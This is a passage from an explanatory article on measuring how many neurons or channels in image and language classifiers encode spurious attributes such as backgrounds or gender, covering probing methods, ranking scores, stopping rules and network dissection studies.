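# How many units encode a spurious attribute in vision and language classifiers

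## What does it mean for a spurious attribute to be spread across units?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a short text, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum to produce a new list. A unit is one entry in that list. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a unit is a channel, which is the response of one small filter that the network slides across the whole image. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a unit is a neuron or hidden dimension. The final layer computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the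 predictions match the labels on a large set of examples.

Training does not distinguish the properties that define a class from those that merely accompany it. If most photographs of ducks also show water, then weights that detect water reduce the training error, just as weights that detect bills and webbed feet do. A spurious attribute is a property that predicts the label in the training data without defining the class. A network that relies on water to recognize ducks does well on photographs like these but poorly when the duck is on a lawn.

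Engineers want to know which units encode a spurious attribute so they can switch those units off. An attribute's spread is how many units encode it and how evenly it is distributed across them.

### Three standard cases

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset in which they controlled the spurious attribute, the background. They cut birds out of existing photographs, labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all others "landbird", and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every image where bird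 and background disagree.

The second case comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, less than 1%.

Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier fails on the exceptions, because they are rare. Researchers therefore usually split the data into groups, one for each combination of class and spurious attribute, and measure worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds test images but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The networks classified at least 99.9% of training images correctly even in the worst group, so they failed only on new images.

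The Waterbirds figure should be discounted slightly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes a known error in the dataset, where three species of landbird are labelled "waterbird". A network that classifies those birds correctly is marked wrong.

For text, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from everything after the opening sentence, which states it. Gender is the spurious attribute, and first names, pronouns and titles reveal it. The simplest classifier, which registers only which words occur, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. The paper reports gaps of this kind between men and women, not worst-group accuracy. When first names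 were removed and the other gendered words were swapped for their opposites, between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the type of classifier, so the classifiers did use those words.

Even after De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and eleven words such as "she" and "mr", new classifiers trained to guess gender from the remaining text were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. Words like "husband" and "mother" were among the strongest remaining clues. Gender is therefore spread over many input words before any network spreads it over units.

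### Four counts

"How many units encode the background?" can mean four different things.

1. How many units respond to it? A unit responds if its activation tends to differ between images with water and images with land. The count depends on how large a difference the researcher demands.
2. How few units suffice to read it? To find out, a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the network's activations, and restricts it to a handful of units. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, did this in language models with k-sparse probes, which may use at most k neurons, after picking promising neurons with a ranking score.
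3. How many units must go before it is unreadable? Here the researcher deletes units, trains a fresh probe on the remainder, and continues until the probe fails.
4. How many units does the classifier use? A unit may carry the background without the later layers making anything of it. No probe can settle this, since a probe is a separate classifier with weights of its own. The researcher has to change the units and watch the network's predictions.

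A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, separates the last question from the others. On its six-level scale of evidence, recovering a feature's value with a decoder supports a claim near the bottom. The claim that the network uses the feature is three levels higher and requires an intervention that changes the network's behaviour.

### A hundred noisy units

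Suppose an artificial layer has 100 units, and each unit equals the background (+1 for water, −1 for land) plus its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single unit predicts the background poorly because the noise is three times the size of the signal. Averaging n units keeps the signal at ±1 but reduces the noise to 3/√n. If the probe guesses "water" whenever the average is positive, it errs only when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(√n/3), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

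| Units averaged | Accuracy in reading the background |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 25 | 95% |
| 75 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 99.96% |

All 100 units respond to the background, but none counts if the researcher requires a unit to reach 65% accuracy on its own. A probe can reach 95% accuracy with any 25 units. Yet after those 25 are deleted, a probe on the other 75 still predicts the background with 99.8% accuracy, and one has to delete 76 units to push the best remaining probe below 95%. A small set of units can therefore be sufficient without being necessary, so finding 25 units that reveal the background does not show that the background is encoded only in those units.

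The example doesn't specify how many units the classifier uses, which depends on the weights in later layers. Suppose the final layer puts weight on only ten of the units. Deleting those ten would end the classifier's reliance on the background. A probe could still predict the background from the other 90 with 99.9% accuracy, and the reliance could return if someone retrained the final layer on the same skewed data.

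The four counts can be equal. If one unit equals the background exactly and the other 99 contain only noise, every count is 1. If a second unit is also an exact copy of the background, the counts differ, because one unit is enough to recover the background but both must be removed to eliminate it.

The results in the table depend heavily on the noise being independent across units. Units in a real network compute from the same image, so they tend to err together. If the noise in every pair of units has a correlation of just 0.1, the background can be read from 25 units with 82% accuracy and from all 100 with 84%. The last 75 units add two points, even though they respond to the background as strongly as the first 25.

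### Units that carry more than one thing

Real units often carry more than the background and noise assumed so far. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts, like the neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice, an example from Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024). Gurnee and colleagues distinguish such units from faceted ones, whose triggers share a meaning, as knives, forks and spoons do. They admit that the distinction is subjective, which makes some units that respond to spurious attributes hard to classify. For example, a unit that fires for lakes and for webbed feet might be polysemantic, or it might be a single detector for things at the waterside.

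A layer is in superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. A feature's direction specifies how much each unit goes up or down when the feature is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. This overlap causes interference, since a readout for one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours, but the interference is small as long as few features are present together.

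Chan wrote the post because researchers often confuse the two ideas. The 100-unit layer shows that one can occur without the other. If the layer also encodes bird type, again as +1 or −1, the first fifty units could equal background plus bird type plus noise, and the other fifty background minus bird type plus noise. Every unit would respond to both properties, which makes it polysemantic. But the layer would hold only two features in 100 dimensions, and their directions would not overlap. Adding the two halves cancels bird type, and subtracting them cancels background. The units look mixed only because of the axes used to describe the layer. Shi and colleagues give the smallest version of this, with two features in two units and the axes turned by 45°.

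Units can also become polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and co-workers on networks wide enough to give every feature its own unit. Random starting weights can still put several features on one unit, and training can leave them there. Chan adds a case in which the task itself calls for mixing features. To multiply x by y, a small network can approximate (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4 and take the difference, and its units will respond to both numbers even though the problem has only two dimensions. Chan suspects that superposition causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models, but has not shown that the other causes occur there. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

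If a layer stores more features than it has units, at least one unit must respond to two or more of them, and both Gurnee and colleagues and Elhage and colleagues treat some polysemantic units as unavoidable in that case. But a particular unit in that layer may still encode only one feature. Suppose a layer of three units uses one for the background, another for the bird's size, and the third for two rare features, one as positive values and the other as negative. The layer is in superposition, but its background unit responds only to the background. Conversely, finding a polysemantic unit does not show that its layer stores more features than it has units.

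Probing the third unit in that layer can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear probe can recover only half the variance of each of the two features, however rare they are. A decoder that handles positive and negative values separately recovers nearly all of it once the features seldom occur together. Whether a feature is readable therefore depends on the kind of probe used.

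### Why the number matters

Removing units works well as a repair only if few units carry the attribute and those units carry little else. The 100-unit layer fails the first condition even in its simple version, where an engineer would have to delete 96 units to reduce the background's readability to 75%. The version with bird type also fails the second condition, because deleting 96 units there, in matched pairs from the two halves, also reduces the readability of bird type, which the classifier is meant to predict, to 75%. Subtracting the average of all the units from each one would erase the background and leave bird type intact, but this edits a direction, and deleting units cannot achieve the same result.

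Some evidence from real networks suggests that a few channels can matter a great deal for images that break the spurious correlation. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, which set to zero the one, two or three channels with the largest loss gradient for each group. Training accuracy shifted by up to 11.96 percentage points in the two minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, but by no more than 2.15 in the two majority groups. Minority training accuracy nearly always fell while test accuracy stayed roughly the same, so zeroing the channels does not repair the classifier. The paper concludes that these channels memorise the minority images, which is different from representing the background.

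*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses silencing as a repair. It finds units whose median activation is higher on a class's misclassified examples than on its correctly classified ones, sets those units to zero and retrains the last layer. It does not try to sort units into spurious and legitimate ones, which Zheng, Ye and Zhang consider inherently hard because deep networks entangle the two kinds of feature. They expect the repaired model to do slightly worse on waterbirds over water and much better on waterbirds over land. In their simplified linear model, though, the weight on the spurious component does not change, and the improvement comes from a better weight on the bird.

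## How are units ranked, and how does a ranking become a count?

To silence the units that encode a spurious attribute, an engineer must first find them among the hundreds or thousands in a layer. Researchers usually rank the units with a score, then train probes on more and more of the top-ranked units until they meet a stopping rule, such as reaching 95% of the accuracy of a probe trained on every unit. The count is the number of units in use when they stop. It depends on the score, the probe and the stopping rule, and changing one of them can triple it.

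Most of the evidence on ranking comes from language models and from attributes like tense or part of speech, which are not spurious. The formulas apply equally to the channels of an image classifier, so the examples here still use bird photographs.

### Scores for ranking units

The simplest score is the difference between a unit's average activation on the two kinds of image. Writing aⱼ for the activation of unit j:

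sⱼ = | mean of aⱼ over water images − mean of aⱼ over land images |

This takes a fraction of a second to compute, but it ignores noise. A unit whose average shifts by 2 but whose activation fluctuates by 30 from image to image outranks a steady unit whose average shifts by 1.

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the background z:

I(aⱼ; z) = Σ_z ∫ p(aⱼ, z) log₂ [ p(aⱼ, z) / (p(aⱼ) p(z)) ] daⱼ

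The mutual information between a unit and an attribute is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 bit if the unit fully determines an evenly split two-way attribute. It also detects a unit whose activation is either very high or very low over water and in between over land, which a difference of means can miss. However, it is slower to estimate, and a linear probe can use only part of such a unit's information because it sets a single threshold on the unit.

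Both scores evaluate each unit separately, so they miss units that help only in combination. Suppose unit A equals the background plus noise, and unit B equals the same noise alone. Subtracting B from A recovers the background exactly, but B's mean difference and mutual information are both zero, so it ranks last on both scores.

A linear probe trained on all the units together would give B a large weight. Researchers therefore also rank units by the size of their weights, |θⱼ|, in a probe that minimises

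−Σ log P(z | a) + λ₁ Σ |θⱼ| + λ₂ Σ θⱼ²

The first term is the prediction error. The λ₁ term, called the L1 or lasso penalty, drives many weights to exactly zero, and the λ₂ term, called the L2 or ridge penalty, shrinks all of them. A probe with both penalties is called an elastic net. A unit with half the activation needs twice the weight for the same effect, so the units have to be put on a common scale before they are ranked by weight. Ranking by weight also works badly when units are duplicated, as explained below.

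None of this shows whether the classifier uses a unit. Gradient-based attribution addresses that by estimating how much the unit affects an output y of the classifier, such as its score for "waterbird". The version that needs the least compute multiplies activation by gradient, aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ, to estimate how far y would fall if the unit went to zero. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) notes that this product is noisy because it relies on the gradient at one point. The product also fails where y has levelled off. If y rises one-for-one with aⱼ until aⱼ reaches 1 and then stays flat, a unit at 2 has a gradient and a score of zero, although zeroing it would lower y by 1.

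Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline activation a′ to the actual one:

IGⱼ = (aⱼ − a′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂aⱼ dt, with the gradient taken at a′ + t(a − a′)

In the levelled-off case with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 for half the path, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct. Integrated gradients has several versions for internal units. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) describes conductance, which moves the network's input along the path and tracks how the unit changes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that recent benchmarks use subtly different formulas, including one that moves the activations directly. Two papers that both report integrated gradients can therefore have computed different scores.

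Attribution scores miss any unit that encodes the background without affecting y. They also give high scores to units unrelated to the background, such as a bill detector. To rank units for the background, a researcher has to compare attributions between images that differ only in background, or choose an output that depends on the background.

The choice of images also affects the other scores, because a spurious attribute is by definition correlated with the class. In the Waterbirds training set, about 85% of the images with water show a waterbird, against under 2% of the images with land. A unit that equals 1 for webbed feet and 0 otherwise ignores the background, yet it would have a mean difference of about 0.83 between water and land. It could easily outrank a noisy water detector. On a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, its mean difference would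 be zero.

### k-sparse probing, step by step

Even with a good score, the best k units taken together need not be the k best units taken singly. Trying every combination is hopeless. The smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 2,048 neurons in each layer, which gives about 7.6 × 10²¹ possible sets of eight. Their procedure uses shortcuts:

1. Collect labelled text and record the activations of one layer's neurons. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, average each neuron over the passage.
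2. Keep the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference and drop the rest.
3. Select k of them. One method, adaptive thresholding, trains an elastic-net probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats with smaller and smaller sets. The other, optimal sparse prediction, runs an exact search for the best set of k.
4. Train a fresh probe on the chosen k neurons alone.
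5. Test it on held-out text, repeat for other values of k and other layers, and plot the best layer's F1 against k.

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged examples that have the attribute) with recall (the share of examples with the attribute that the probe flags): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For a rare attribute, F1 is more informative than accuracy, because a probe that never flags an example has high accuracy but zero recall.

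The exact search may not find the optimal neurons in practice, because it is so slow that Gurnee and colleagues ran it on only 50 pre-filtered neurons, with a one-minute limit that it often hit. A neuron like unit B would not pass the filter. No special search is needed for k = 1. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of neurons in models of tabular data, fits a one-neuron probe to every neuron and keeps the best.

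Gurnee and colleagues compared the selection methods across all their models and features:

| How the neurons were chosen | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 4 | F1, k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Weights with an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse prediction | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

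All the sensible rankings easily beat a random one, but they differ from each other by at most 0.02. The random neurons do surprisingly well at k = 8. Since the filter was applied before every experiment, they probably came from the 1,024 most promising neurons in the layer.

Precision and recall are also clues to what the chosen units respond to. High recall with low precision means that the units fire whenever the attribute is present but also at other times, so they are either polysemantic or tuned to something broader. High precision with low recall suggests that they are tuned to something narrower. In the largest model, Gurnee and colleagues probed for passive verbs and found a neuron that fired on all of them but also on neighbouring prepositions. They found another neuron while probing for verbs in general, which fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. Similarly, a probe for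 water backgrounds could find a unit that responds to blue surfaces in general or one that responds only to surf.

These figures also depend on the negative examples. One neuron identified titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw text. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negatives to affect the score.

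A curve that keeps climbing with k is ambiguous too, because many polysemantic units may share the attribute or the attribute may be a union of narrower ones. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, so a probe for "athlete" needs several neurons even if each responds to only one sport. "Water" could likewise be split between an ocean unit and a lake unit.

### What sparse probing found in 2023

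Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of the day, so the results are best read as describing small language models.

Early layers spread features such as the phrase "social security" over a few polysemantic neurons. Three neurons in one layer each fired for that phrase and many unrelated ones, but their sum separated it almost perfectly from the other word pairs in the test. Some neurons in middle layers seemed dedicated to a single broad context, such as French text or Go code. Zeroing one French neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest.

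Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but the effect varied by feature. Some features had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Others had one general neuron in a smaller model but several specialised neurons in a larger one, so their count went up. Part-of-speech features hardly changed with model size.

Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that coded for a person's gender, which can be a spurious attribute, but removing them barely reduced the models' ability to classify people by gender. They suggest that these neurons only respond to information computed earlier, or that other neurons duplicate them.

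### From a curve to a count

To turn a curve of F1 or accuracy into a count, someone has to choose where to stop. The table shows how much the count depends on that choice for the artificial layer of 100 noisy units described earlier. It applies four reasonable stopping rules to the layer's accuracy curve, first with independent noise and then with noise correlated at 0.1 between units.

| Stopping rule | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
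|---|---|---|
| Stop when the next unit adds less than 1 point | 12 | 6 |
| Reach 95% of the full accuracy | 25 | 17 |
| Reach 95% of the full gain over chance | 35 | 36 |
| Come within 0.5 points of the full accuracy | 59 | 67 |

The same layer encodes the background in 12 units under one rule and 59 under another, and the choice of rule also changes which layer appears more spread out. Correlated noise makes the count smaller under the first two rules and larger under the last. A published count is therefore hard to interpret without its rule and the full accuracy, and counts from papers with different rules are not comparable.

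Real networks show the same sensitivity. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, ranked the hidden dimensions of several language models by elastic-net weights. They added 1% of the dimensions at a time, retrained the probe, and stopped once its accuracy was within δ points of a probe on all of them. They reported counts for two values of δ:

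| Model and task | All dimensions | δ = 0.5 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, part of speech | 9,984 | 400 | 250 |
| BERT, syntactic category | 9,984 | 1,500 | 698 |
| XLNet, syntactic category | 9,984 | 1,500 | 734 |
| Transformer ELMo, syntactic category | 7,168 | 2,365 | 716 |

Transformer ELMo needs more than 1.5 times as many dimensions as XLNet to encode syntactic category under the strict rule, but slightly fewer than XLNet under the loose rule.

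### Why an L1 penalty understates spread

Suppose units A and B are exact copies and the probe needs a total weight of w on them. Every split of w into two positive weights gives the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, λ₁w, so the L1 penalty doesn't favour sharing the weight. The L2 penalty, λ₂(θ_A² + θ_B²), is smallest when each unit gets w/2. If B's activations are instead 10% larger than A's, the probe can get the same effect from B with less weight, so the L1 penalty puts all the weight on B and none on A. The L2 penalty still gives both units weight, in a ratio of 1.1 to 1 in B's favour. Counting the nonzero weights therefore gives one unit under L1 and two under L2 for the same network.

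The same problem arises with imperfect copies. Under an L1 penalty, a weight stays at zero unless changing it would reduce the prediction error at a rate above λ₁. Once B has accounted for most of the water images, A can reduce only the remaining errors, so it may get zero weight even if it is a strong water detector. The number of nonzero weights is therefore closer to the number of units that suffice to read an attribute than to the number that respond to it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probes can miss redundant neurons. They therefore delete the selected neurons, probe again and repeat, which instead counts how many units must be removed before the attribute can no longer be read.

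Scores that ignore redundancy err in the opposite direction. A mean-difference ranking puts ten near-copies of a unit together at the top, so the curve rises slowly and the stopping rule counts more units than necessary. This may be why L1 weights did worse than mean differences at k = 1 but better at k = 8 in the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues.

Ranking units by removing each one in turn and measuring the damage also fails when units are redundant. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, studied six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They switched off nearly all the other neurons of the same type in those layers, then removed the six in every combination. Removing all six shifted the next-word probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence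 of 4.56, where 0 means no change. The shift was 0.06 with all six in place and between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one missing, so a ranking by single removals would put all six near the bottom.

### A good probe can hide a poor ranking

Researchers commonly judge a ranking by how well a probe performs with its top units. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argued that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They ranked the 768 hidden dimensions in a layer of multilingual BERT by mean difference, by the weights of a linear probe, and by a greedy search that repeatedly adds the dimension that most improves a Gaussian probe. A Gaussian probe models the activations for each value of the attribute as a bell curve. They then tested each ranking, its reverse and a random order with both the linear and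 the Gaussian probe. Their 156 cases covered nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes and three layers.

In almost half of these, every ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even bottom-ranked dimensions than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked dimensions. Sometimes the Gaussian probe failed, and the linear probe outperformed it with a random or reversed order. Comparing only the two standard pairings, each probe with its own ranking, would have led to the wrong conclusion about the rankings. On small sets, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian method's ranking than with its own.

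Part of the Gaussian probe's success was memorisation. Antverg and Belinkov checked this by assigning random labels to words and measuring how well each probe learned them. They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on random labels selectivity, and it was larger for the linear probe once it had enough dimensions. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, later found that a linear probe identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy even with 100 randomly chosen BERT dimensions, against 98% for the best ranking.

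The other half of Antverg and Belinkov's argument is that a network may not use what it encodes. To test this they set probes aside, changed the top-ranked dimensions and watched which word the model predicted. They moved each dimension toward its average for a different value of the attribute, with larger steps for higher-ranked dimensions:

aⱼ → aⱼ + αⱼ (average of aⱼ for the new value − average of aⱼ for the old value)

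A successful change turns "makes" into "made" rather than an unrelated word. For Spanish grammatical gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 dimensions by mean difference made 49% of predictions wrong, and in 37% of all predictions the word was right but its gender had changed. Setting the same 50 dimensions to zero made only 1% of predictions wrong and never changed the gender. In most cases, about 400 of the 768 dimensions in that layer could be set to zero without affecting the error rate.

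Mean difference had usually done worse than the other two rankings in the probing tests, but in most cases it was the best at changing the attribute in multilingual BERT, and it needed fewer dimensions. For English tense in layer 2, the effect levelled off after 30 dimensions ranked by mean difference, 60 ranked by linear weights and 150 ranked by the Gaussian search. Mean difference was less precise, since it also selected dimensions that the model uses for other purposes, and in a second model, XLM-R, linear weights did about as well. Still, the result suggests that the background channels ranked highest by probe accuracy may not be the best ones to silence.

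### Do the scores agree?

Fan and colleagues compared six rankings in three language models, including one that measures how far a neuron's strong activations overlap with the examples of a concept. They assumed that a neuron is more likely to matter if several methods select it. Mean difference and elastic-net weights agreed most, sharing up to 66% of their top neurons. Ridge weights shared at most 29% with any other method, perhaps because they favour groups of correlated neurons. Even the method with the highest average overlap shared only 27% of its top neurons with the others. They concede that a group of similar methods could outvote a better one.

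Consistency is weak evidence that a ranking is correct in any case. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of ranking rows in language models, where a row is the set of weights that produces one output dimension. They ranked rows by general importance, not by any one attribute, and zeroed the 30% that each method placed lowest. If a ranking is correct, this should do almost no harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking by average activation gave nearly the same order from 8 text samples as from 128 (a correlation of 0.994), but zeroing the bottom 30% raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to about 140,000. Ranking by integrated gradients was slightly less stable, with a correlation of 0.965, but zeroing its bottom 30% gave a perplexity of 98.

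Other recent comparisons also suggest that raw activation ranks units poorly. In *Shannon observables* (2025), which tested tiny digit classifiers with three hidden layers of five neurons, a neuron's average activation correlated with the damage from removing it at 0.24, −0.20 and 0.29 in the three layers. Only a score based on information theory correlated significantly in every layer. Shilov and colleagues used eight scores to search for small groups of neurons that were both necessary and sufficient for a prediction. Activation times gradient yielded such a group in at least one layer for 9.9% of prompts, the gradient alone for 6.3% and activation alone for 2.7%, which was no better than the 2.9% from shuffled groups.

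For demographic attributes, the best ranking score seems to depend on the attribute. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) ranked features in Gemma-2-9B by integrated gradients and by correlation with a demographic label. These features, used as units instead of neurons, were the outputs of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Zeroing the features ranked highest by integrated gradients reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still match names to demographic groups. For stereotypes about education, the correlation ranking worked better, and removing the features ranked highest by integrated gradients increased the bias.

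## How many concepts does one unit carry, and how many units does one concept need?

A ranking identifies the units that encode one attribute but reveals little about what else those units encode, which an engineer needs to know before silencing them. Dissection studies instead start with a unit and compare its activations with hundreds of labelled concepts, mostly ordinary ones such as water, beds and sports fields. Their findings are also relevant to spurious attributes, because a concept such as water is a legitimate feature for recognising scenes but a spurious one for recognising birds.

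### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set out the standard procedure for convolutional networks. It uses Broden, a collection of over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the pixels that show the concept, while scene and texture labels cover the whole image. For each channel, the steps are:

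1. Run all the images through the network, record the channel's activation at every position, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
2. Enlarge the channel's activation map, which is much coarser than the image, to the resolution of the labels by interpolating between neighbouring values.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
4. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels that have both the mark and the label, divided by the number that have at least one of them, with both numbers summed over the collection.
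5. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, give the channel that concept as its label.

Suppose the collection contains 10 million pixels and a channel marks 50,000 of them. Water covers 200,000 pixels, of which the channel marks 30,000. The union is 50,000 + 200,000 − 30,000 = 220,000, so the IoU is 30,000 / 220,000 = 0.136. The same calculation for two more concepts gives:

| Concept | Pixels with the label | Of these, marked by the channel | Union | IoU |
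|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 200,000 | 30,000 | 220,000 | 0.136 |
| Boat | 60,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.100 |
| Piano | 40,000 | 6,000 | 84,000 | 0.071 |

All three concepts pass the cut-off, but the channel is labelled only as a water detector. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one unit may detect several concepts, but they keep only the top label for their analysis. A count of boat channels in this layer would therefore omit this one, and silencing it to remove water would also weaken the network's response to boats and pianos.

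The cut-off is lenient. A channel that marks as many pixels as the concept covers can pass with under 8% of its marked pixels on the concept. Changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors, but Bau and colleagues found that it does not change which networks have more of them. They also asked people to check the labels for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable channels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

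The 0.5% threshold also causes a problem for spurious backgrounds. If a channel marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept fills 20% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.025, even if every marked pixel is correct. No concept that fills more than 12.5% of the pixels can pass the IoU cutoff. Water fills more than that in a collection like Waterbirds, so dissecting a network with those images could turn up no water detectors, however many channels respond to water.

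### How many concepts does one unit respond to?

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described each unit with a logical formula instead of a single label. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. For each channel, they started with single concepts, added another with AND, OR or AND NOT, kept the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeated until the formulas contained ten concepts. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

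The formulas show what a single label leaves out. One channel's best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula raised this to 0.17 by adding pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, so the channel detects sports fields in general. Another channel's description changed from "bookcase" to a mixture of bookcases, fire stations, video shops and garage doors. A third channel's best single concept was "river", but its IoU of 0.035 was too low for Network Dissection to label the channel. Adding bridges and rope bridges raised the IoU to 0.066. A count of river detectors would omit this channel, even though silencing it could change how the network handles rivers.

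Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen channels and judged 40 (31%) to be polysemantic. Of the other 88 channels, 50 had formulas whose words were related in meaning. Another 28 responded to unrelated things that look alike, such as cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails. The remaining ten detected a narrower version of a concept, such as water that is not blue. The 31% depends on spotting the visual resemblance in those 28 cases, and a reader who went by the words alone would call 68 channels (53%) polysemantic.

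The 31% figure also covers only each channel's strongest 0.5% of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a channel's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each. Across all ranges, about 85% of 128 sampled channels responded to unrelated concepts. Many of the formulas were just unions of colours, such as black or blue or grey, which the paper interprets as a sign that the channel does not recognise anything specific in that range, so the 85% may include activations that carry no concept. But later layers receive the weak activations as well as the strong ones, and silencing a channel removes both, so the 31% probably understates the side effects of silencing.

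In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured sharing in the language model Gemma-2-2B without any formulas. For each concept in a dataset, they took the 80 hidden dimensions with the highest average activation. They divided the number of dimensions that appeared in all the concepts' sets by the number that appeared in at least one. This share was about 38% for four parts of speech, which means that between 36 and 57 of each part of speech's 80 dimensions were also in all three other sets. It was about 9% for the 14 topic classes of DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because being in all 14 sets is a stricter requirement than being in all four.

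High average activation is also a poor sign that a dimension encodes a concept. A dimension that is equally high for every input would appear in all the sets while carrying no information about any concept. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared the full distribution of a dimension's activations for each of the k concepts:

D = √{ [ H(average of the k distributions) − average of the k values of H ] / log₂ k }

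Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the dimension behaves identically for every concept and 1 if its distributions for different concepts do not overlap. When the concepts are equally common, D² is the mutual information between dimension and concept, as a fraction of the information needed to identify the concept. The average D in Gemma was between 0.31 and 0.41 across five datasets. It was 0.34 for parts of speech, and a dimension with that score supplies about 12% of the information needed to tell the four parts of speech apart. The typical hidden dimension therefore carries only part of the information about a concept, and identifying the concept reliably takes several dimensions.

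Across datasets and models, higher average separability correlated with more selective suppression of a concept. The correlation was 0.77 for methods that suppress a unit only at activations typical of the concept, and 0.66 for methods that set the unit to zero. A shared unit can therefore still be useful for editing if its activations differ enough between concepts.

### How many units share a label?

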